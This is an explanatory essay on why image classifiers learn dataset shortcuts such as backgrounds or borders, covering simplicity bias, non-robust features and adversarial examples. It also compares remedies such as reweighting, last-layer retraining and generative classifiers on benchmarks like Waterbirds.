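*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) presents evidence that a model's size matters more for robustness than the size of its training set. It measures how often six kinds of "attack" succeeded against 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks included random noise, masks over parts of the picture, edited objects and ImageNet-R's artwork. A tenfold increase in data reduced the attacks' success rate by about 3.2 per cent on average, and a tenfold increase in model size by about 13.4 per cent. At those rates, going from the smallest training set to the largest would help about as much as making a model ten times as big.

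However, how often an attack succeeds is a different measure from effective robustness. Larger models are usually more accurate on ordinary pictures, and an attack may succeed less often on them for that reason alone. The comparison also uses existing models, which differ in many ways besides size. The same study found that DINOv2, which was trained on carefully selected images, did better than some models trained on far more images, so the small effect of quantity is not evidence that data are unimportant.

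Architecture clearly matters for accuracy, including accuracy on shifted pictures, and this may be all that someone choosing a classifier cares about. But the well-matched comparisons of common designs found little difference in effective robustness, while changing the training images often made a large difference. VOLO may be an exception. To show this, researchers would need to train it and an older design on the same images with the same method, then compare versions that are equally accurate on ordinary photographs.

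## Why training favours dataset quirks

Changing the training images can change which cues a network relies on, because any cue that predicts the label can help lower the loss, whether or not it belongs to the object. But a network doesn't use all predictive cues equally. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the image. A field of grass that fills the frame is more available than the outline of a small cow, so a network may rely more on the grass even if the outline is more predictive.

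### The first step of training

To see how this happens, suppose a classifier has to separate two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, using two numbers for each image. The first represents shape and always matches the label, but is faint, at $0.1y$. The second represents background and is ten times as strong, but it equals $y$ in only 95 per cent of the images and $-y$ in the rest. (For X-rays, the second number could represent the hospital instead.) The classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score $z$. The sign of $z$ is its predicted label, and the penalty is the logistic loss, $\ln(1 + e^{-yz})$.

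Both weights start at zero. The first step, of size $\eta$, changes each weight by $\eta/2$ times the average of the label multiplied by the cue:

$$w_{\text{shape}} = \tfrac{\eta}{2}(0.1) = 0.05\eta, \qquad w_{\text{background}} = \tfrac{\eta}{2}(0.95 - 0.05) = 0.45\eta$$

The classifier then multiplies each cue by its weight, so shape contributes $0.05\eta \times 0.1 = 0.005\eta$ to the score and background contributes $0.45\eta$, 90 times as much. A cue's strength affects both the weight the classifier learns and how much the cue adds to the score when the classifier uses that weight. If both cues had been equally strong, shape would have contributed slightly more ($0.5\eta$ against $0.45\eta$).

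The classifier now classifies every image by its background. It is right on 95 per cent of both the training images and held-out images from the same collection. On images where the background is unrelated to the label, it is right half the time.

### Thousands of steps later

The table continues this calculation with a step size of 1. The contributions are those for an image whose background agrees with its label.

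| Steps | Shape's contribution | Background's contribution | Accuracy in training (%) | Accuracy where background is unrelated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.45 | 95 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 2.8 | 95 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 2.2 | 95 | 50 |
| 3,000 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 100 | 100 |
| 5,000 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 100 | 100 |

The classifier needs one step to reach 95 per cent accuracy and about 2,400 to reach 100. Progress is slow because, under the logistic loss, images that the classifier already gets right with confidence have little effect on the weights. If shape had no weight, the background weight would level off at $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$, where the classifier gives the label that matches the background a probability of 95 per cent. Each ordinary image would then affect the weights a tenth as much as it did at the start. The exceptions would still have a large effect, but there are few of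 them.

With enough training, this classifier comes to rely almost entirely on shape. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) cites a 2018 result by Soudry and others about linear classifiers that can get every training image right. Gradient descent on the logistic loss moves such a classifier towards the maximum-margin solution, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training image. In this example, that solution uses only shape, so the background weight becomes small compared with the growing weight on shape, though it never returns to zero.

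Most training runs stop long before this limit. Geirhos and colleagues make a similar point about cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is the same as the logistic loss when there are two classes. They argue that it encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. They compare this to blocking, in which an animal that has learned to expect food after a flash of light sometimes fails to learn that a second signal, added later, predicts the food equally well.

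### Memorising the exceptions

A large network can also fit the exceptions without learning shape. Suppose each of 100 training images has one accidental detail that is as strong as the background and appears in no other image. The classifier can use the background for the 95 ordinary images and memorise the accidental details of the other five.

The maximum-margin solution now gives the background 4.5 times as much influence as shape and uses the accidental details to correct the five exceptions. Training accuracy is 100 per cent. New images don't have those details, so accuracy is 95 per cent on a held-out test and 50 per cent where the background is unrelated to the label. More training doesn't help, because the classifier is already moving towards this solution.

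More images help. With 1,000 images, there are 50 exceptions to memorise, and the maximum-margin solution gives shape about twice as much influence as the background. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated data with a reliable cue, a misleading cue and about a thousand numbers that were just noise. Logistic regression put considerable weight on the misleading cue until it had thousands of training examples.

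Researchers use the word overfitting for both memorisation and reliance on shortcuts. Memorisation can preserve a shortcut by removing the errors that would otherwise have pushed the classifier towards learning the object.

### Simple cues in neural networks

Real networks can also ignore a cue completely. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made pictures by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class always paired a 0 with a car and the other a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Shuffling the digits among the test pictures reduced the networks' performance to chance, but shuffling the photographs hardly changed it.

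Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows. In one synthetic dataset, the simplest feature gives 95 per cent accuracy with a single straight boundary. Each of the other features gives 100 per cent, but needs a boundary with four pieces because the two classes alternate in five bands. Networks relied only on the simplest feature, which lowered their accuracy even on new data of the same kind. They learned the complex features quickly when nothing simpler was available, so those features were not too hard to learn.

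These experiments show what can happen, but ordinary photographs rarely offer such a clear choice. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that researchers use partly artificial datasets because they have no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Morwani and colleagues rigorously define the term for networks with one hidden layer and prove that these networks have a simplicity bias.

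### Separating reliability from ease

A good classifier should sometimes use a less reliable cue, because two imperfect cues together can predict the label better than one alone. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each trained model with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data. They say a model has a shortcut bias if it relies more than the optimal classifier does on the less reliable but more available cue.

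Researchers generated data with two cues and varied how predictive and how strong each one was. In one test, the shortcut was right 85 per cent of the time and the other cue 90 per cent, but the shortcut was 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier did. This bias was larger in deeper networks and almost absent in linear models. It appeared when the researchers added a single layer of non-linear units, such as ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero.

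The linear classifier in the worked example favoured the stronger cue only temporarily. In Hermann and colleagues' data the two classes overlap, so a fully trained linear classifier learns the best combination of the cues, and making one cue stronger only reduces its weight. Non-linear networks don't correct for a cue's strength in this way.

Hermann and colleagues also analysed a very wide network with one layer of ReLUs. In their approximation, the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the cue's strength and $\mu$ is the distance of each class's average from zero before scaling. More reliable cues have a larger $\mu$. The network would therefore be more sensitive to a cue that is right 85 per cent of the time than to one that is right 90 per cent of the time if the first were about 1.24 times as strong. This predicts the direction of the bias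 but gives little indication of its size, because the difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative of their measure.

They also trained ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square, each with a colour that helped to predict the label. The network favoured the larger object, even when its colour was the less reliable cue. On Waterbirds, a standard dataset of land birds and waterbirds pictured against land or water, a ResNet-18 relied on the background more than the background's reliability justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at recognising birds on mismatched backgrounds. The background's area is therefore one reason why a network might use it instead of the object.

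### When exceptions are rare

A shortcut can survive even when a network doesn't memorise the exceptions. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied networks that receive new examples at every step and so have nothing to memorise. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the usual method of training on small batches.

Each example is a list of values, each +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two values differ, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither value alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them. The third value is the shortcut, which agrees with the label in all but a share $\lambda$ of the examples. The other values are random.

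LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a network with one layer of ReLUs learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. The shortcut then makes the network confident on ordinary examples, which reduces their effect on the weights and suppresses learning of the XOR rule. If exceptions are rare enough, the network gets nearly every ordinary example right and nearly every exception wrong after training on as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

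The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the lists get longer. In simulations where the share of exceptions was fixed and large enough, the networks learned the XOR rule later in training but kept the shortcut. Some units responded to the rule and others to the shortcut.

A simplified model of a single unit gives an idea of the delay. The unit's response to the XOR rule grows at a rate of

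$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

The rate falls from about 0.28 with 5 per cent exceptions to about 0.05 with 0.5 per cent, so learning is roughly five times slower. The logarithm for 5 per cent is 2.94, which is where the background weight levelled off in the worked example.

An experiment with photographs shows the same dependence on exceptions. In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong (2026) added coloured borders to CIFAR-10 pictures, using a different colour for each of the ten classes. They varied how often the border colour matched the class in training, then tested a small convolutional network on pictures without borders.

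| Training borders with the right colour (%) | Accuracy without borders (%) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 78.2 |
| 80 | 74.8 |
| 95 | 58.5 |
| 100 | 10.2 |

When the shortcut had no exceptions, the network did no better than guessing. With 5 per cent exceptions, it learned a good deal about the objects, so a strong shortcut does not always prevent the network from learning anything else. In the JPEG experiment, accuracy also fell as compression predicted the class more strongly.

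Truong and Truong's explanation is less convincing than their data. They propose that networks abandon shortcuts because of weight decay, a common method that shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step. This explanation depends on shortcut solutions having larger weights than solutions based on the object, but they assume the opposite elsewhere in the paper. Accuracy on images without borders was also 58 to 69 per cent with the weakest weight decay, which should have let the shortcut persist, and 55 to 58 per cent with intermediate values, which should have helped. On Waterbirds, none of the weight decay values they tried raised accuracy on the hardest group above about 9 per cent.

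They also found that the network's design mattered. When 95 per cent of the training pictures had the right border colour, a ResNet-18 with its standard normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, scored 78.1 per cent on pictures without borders. It scored 69.8 per cent without those layers and 50.5 per cent with a different kind of normalisation. Each figure comes from a single run, and some of the difference may come from how well each design learns in general.

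### Cues that people cannot see

In the examples so far, a person could tell which cue belonged to the object. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many useful cues are invisible to people. An adversarial example is an image with a tiny change, usually imperceptible, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues propose that the change alters real patterns that help predict the label. Researchers had often attributed such failures to flaws in the network or to chance effects of a limited training set.

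They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. For labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of $y f(x)$ is above zero. It is robust if it remains useful after an adversary makes the worst small change $\delta$ to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered images but can be made misleading by changes too small for a person to notice. For example, suppose 10,000 pixels are each 0.01 brighter than average in cat pictures and 0.01 darker in dog pictures, while each pixel also varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel is almost useless for telling cats from dogs, but the average of all 10,000 gives the right answer 84 per cent of the time. Darkening every pixel of a cat picture by 0.02, which a person would not notice, usually makes that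 average point to "dog".

To test whether networks can learn from such features alone, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They changed each image very slightly so that an ordinary network misclassified it, and used that wrong class as the image's new label. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

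A person would learn nothing useful from this training set, because the pictures labelled "cat" show all sorts of things. Yet the new network classified ordinary test pictures well. In one version, the researchers relabelled the pictures by a fixed rule, so that every dog, for instance, was labelled "cat". A network that learned the visible shapes would call every dog in the test set a cat. The network still generalised to the correct labels, so it must have learned from the tiny changes.

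Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features. They took a network made robust by adversarial training and built new training pictures that kept only the features it used. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a classifier that was accurate and fairly resistant to adversarial changes. Vulnerability to such changes therefore depends partly on the training data.

Not all adversarial examples use non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates those that do from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular network. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge other causes.

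These results complicate the distinction between object and quirk, because a cue people can't see can still be a real property of the object. Fine fur texture might distinguish cats from dogs in any sharp photograph, while compression artefacts might do so only in one collection. Both could be non-robust features, and both would help classify held-out images from that collection. Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on new images from the same source as the training images. Their experiments therefore show that non-robust features are not just memorised noise, but not whether those features would work on another collection.

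Whether people can see a cue therefore doesn't determine whether it works outside the dataset. The grass behind a cow is easy to see, but it is still a shortcut. A fine pattern in fur may be useful everywhere, but relying on it may make the classifier easy to fool.

### Rebalancing the training images

One remedy is to make the shortcut less predictive. In the worked example, the researcher could count each exception 19 times, so that the background disagreed with the label as often as it agreed. The first training step would then leave the background's weight at zero and change only the weight on shape, and the classifier would be right on every image after that step. Training on a wider range of photographs can have a similar effect if the new ones break the link between background and label.

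To rebalance the data exactly, a researcher has to know what the shortcut is and which training images contain it. The data must also include some images where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so that training can count them more heavily. Even then, a large network might memorise these few images instead of learning from them.

Just Train Twice, which Liu and others proposed in 2021, is meant to find the exceptions automatically. It trains one network briefly, picks out the images with a high loss and trains a second network with more weight on those images. As LaBonte and Muthukumar point out, this assumes that networks learn the shortcut before the object. In the worked example, the method would pick out exactly the exceptions, because they are the only images the classifier gets wrong after one step. In real data, images can also have a high loss because they are blurred or mislabelled.

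A researcher who doesn't know the shortcut can also look for it in the training images. Bacha and George's method takes one test image, finds the training images that most influenced the network's answer, and marks the regions of those images that mattered. They report that this reveals shortcuts based on small patches that ordinary saliency maps miss. A person still has to recognise the marked region as a shortcut, which is difficult if the cue is invisible.

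### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed Deep Feature Reweighting in 2022. It keeps the network's features and retrains only the last layer, which combines them into an answer. The retraining uses a set of images balanced so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Researchers need to know the shortcut, but only for the images in this set.

Retraining the last layer works only if the network has learned to represent the object but gives it too little weight. This is sometimes true. For example, the ordinary ResNet-50 classified images mostly by texture but also had features that contained information about shape. On ObjectNet, however, retraining the last layer recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

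LaBonte and Muthukumar's results suggest that the assumption should hold when the training data contains enough exceptions to the shortcut. In their simulations of this case, separate units learned the shortcut and the correct rule, so a new last layer could give more weight to the units that had learned the rule. When exceptions were very rare, the network hardly learned the rule, so a new last layer would have little to use.

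### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of each label given the image, $p(y \mid x)$, and can do this with one good cue. A generative classifier learns how probable an image is for each label, $p(x \mid y)$, and predicts the label with the largest $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$. A generative model of waterbird pictures has to represent the bird as well as the water.

Li and colleagues built such classifiers from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify a picture, they add noise to it many times and have the model estimate the noise once for each possible label. They then choose the label that gives the smallest error. They don't need to know anything about the shortcut in advance.

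The researchers compared this method with others on five standard benchmarks. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a person in a photograph has blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. Camelyon17 contains microscope images from three hospitals for training and a fourth for testing. FMoW contains satellite images from different regions and periods. CivilComments contains online comments, so the researchers used a language model instead of a diffusion model. The harder test measures accuracy on the new hospital for Camelyon17 and, for the others, on the group with the lowest accuracy, such as birds on a mismatched background.

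| Benchmark | Usual test, ordinary training | Usual test, generative | Harder test, ordinary training | Harder test, Just Train Twice | Harder test, balanced classes | Harder test, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 31.6 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 42.1 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 65.8 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 26.1 | 35.8 |
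| CivilComments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 55.6 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifiers did best on all five harder tests, by a large margin on Waterbirds and by half a point on CelebA. But they lost nearly 11 points on the usual CivilComments test.

The comparison puts the other remedies at a disadvantage, because Li and colleagues gave none of the methods any information about the shortcut. The column for balanced classes therefore shows a reduced version of Deep Feature Reweighting, which equalises the number of images per class but not how often each background occurs within a class. This version helped on CelebA, but it doesn't test the method as Kirichenko and colleagues intended it. Li and colleagues also trained every network from scratch, whereas most people start from a network already trained on a large dataset.

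The diffusion models were also much larger than the ordinary classifiers, with 395 million weights compared with 26 million in a ResNet-50. Size is unlikely to explain the result, because larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, the researchers trained the same architecture separately with each objective, and accuracy on the worst group was 35.7 per cent with the ordinary objective and 61.4 per cent with the generative one.

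They also measured how strongly the training comments affected the weights. With ordinary training, comments that fit the shortcut quickly stopped having an effect, as in the worked example. This did not happen with generative training, because a model can always improve its description of an example.

The main practical drawback of diffusion models as classifiers is that they have to process each picture many times for every possible label. Li and colleagues say this currently takes too much computation to be practical.

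A generative classifier can also choose the wrong cue. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple classifier of this kind, divides the difference between the class averages by the variance within each class, so rescaling a cue does not change its contribution. In the worked example, suppose shape varies slightly around $0.1y$, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Its typical contribution is proportional to $0.1^2/0.03^2 = 11.1$, compared with $0.9/0.19 = 4.7$ for the background, so shape outweighs the background. If the standard deviation is 0.1, shape's contribution falls to 1 and the background outweighs it. Similarly, when Li and colleagues made the reliable cue in their simulated data more variable, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both the usual and the harder test.
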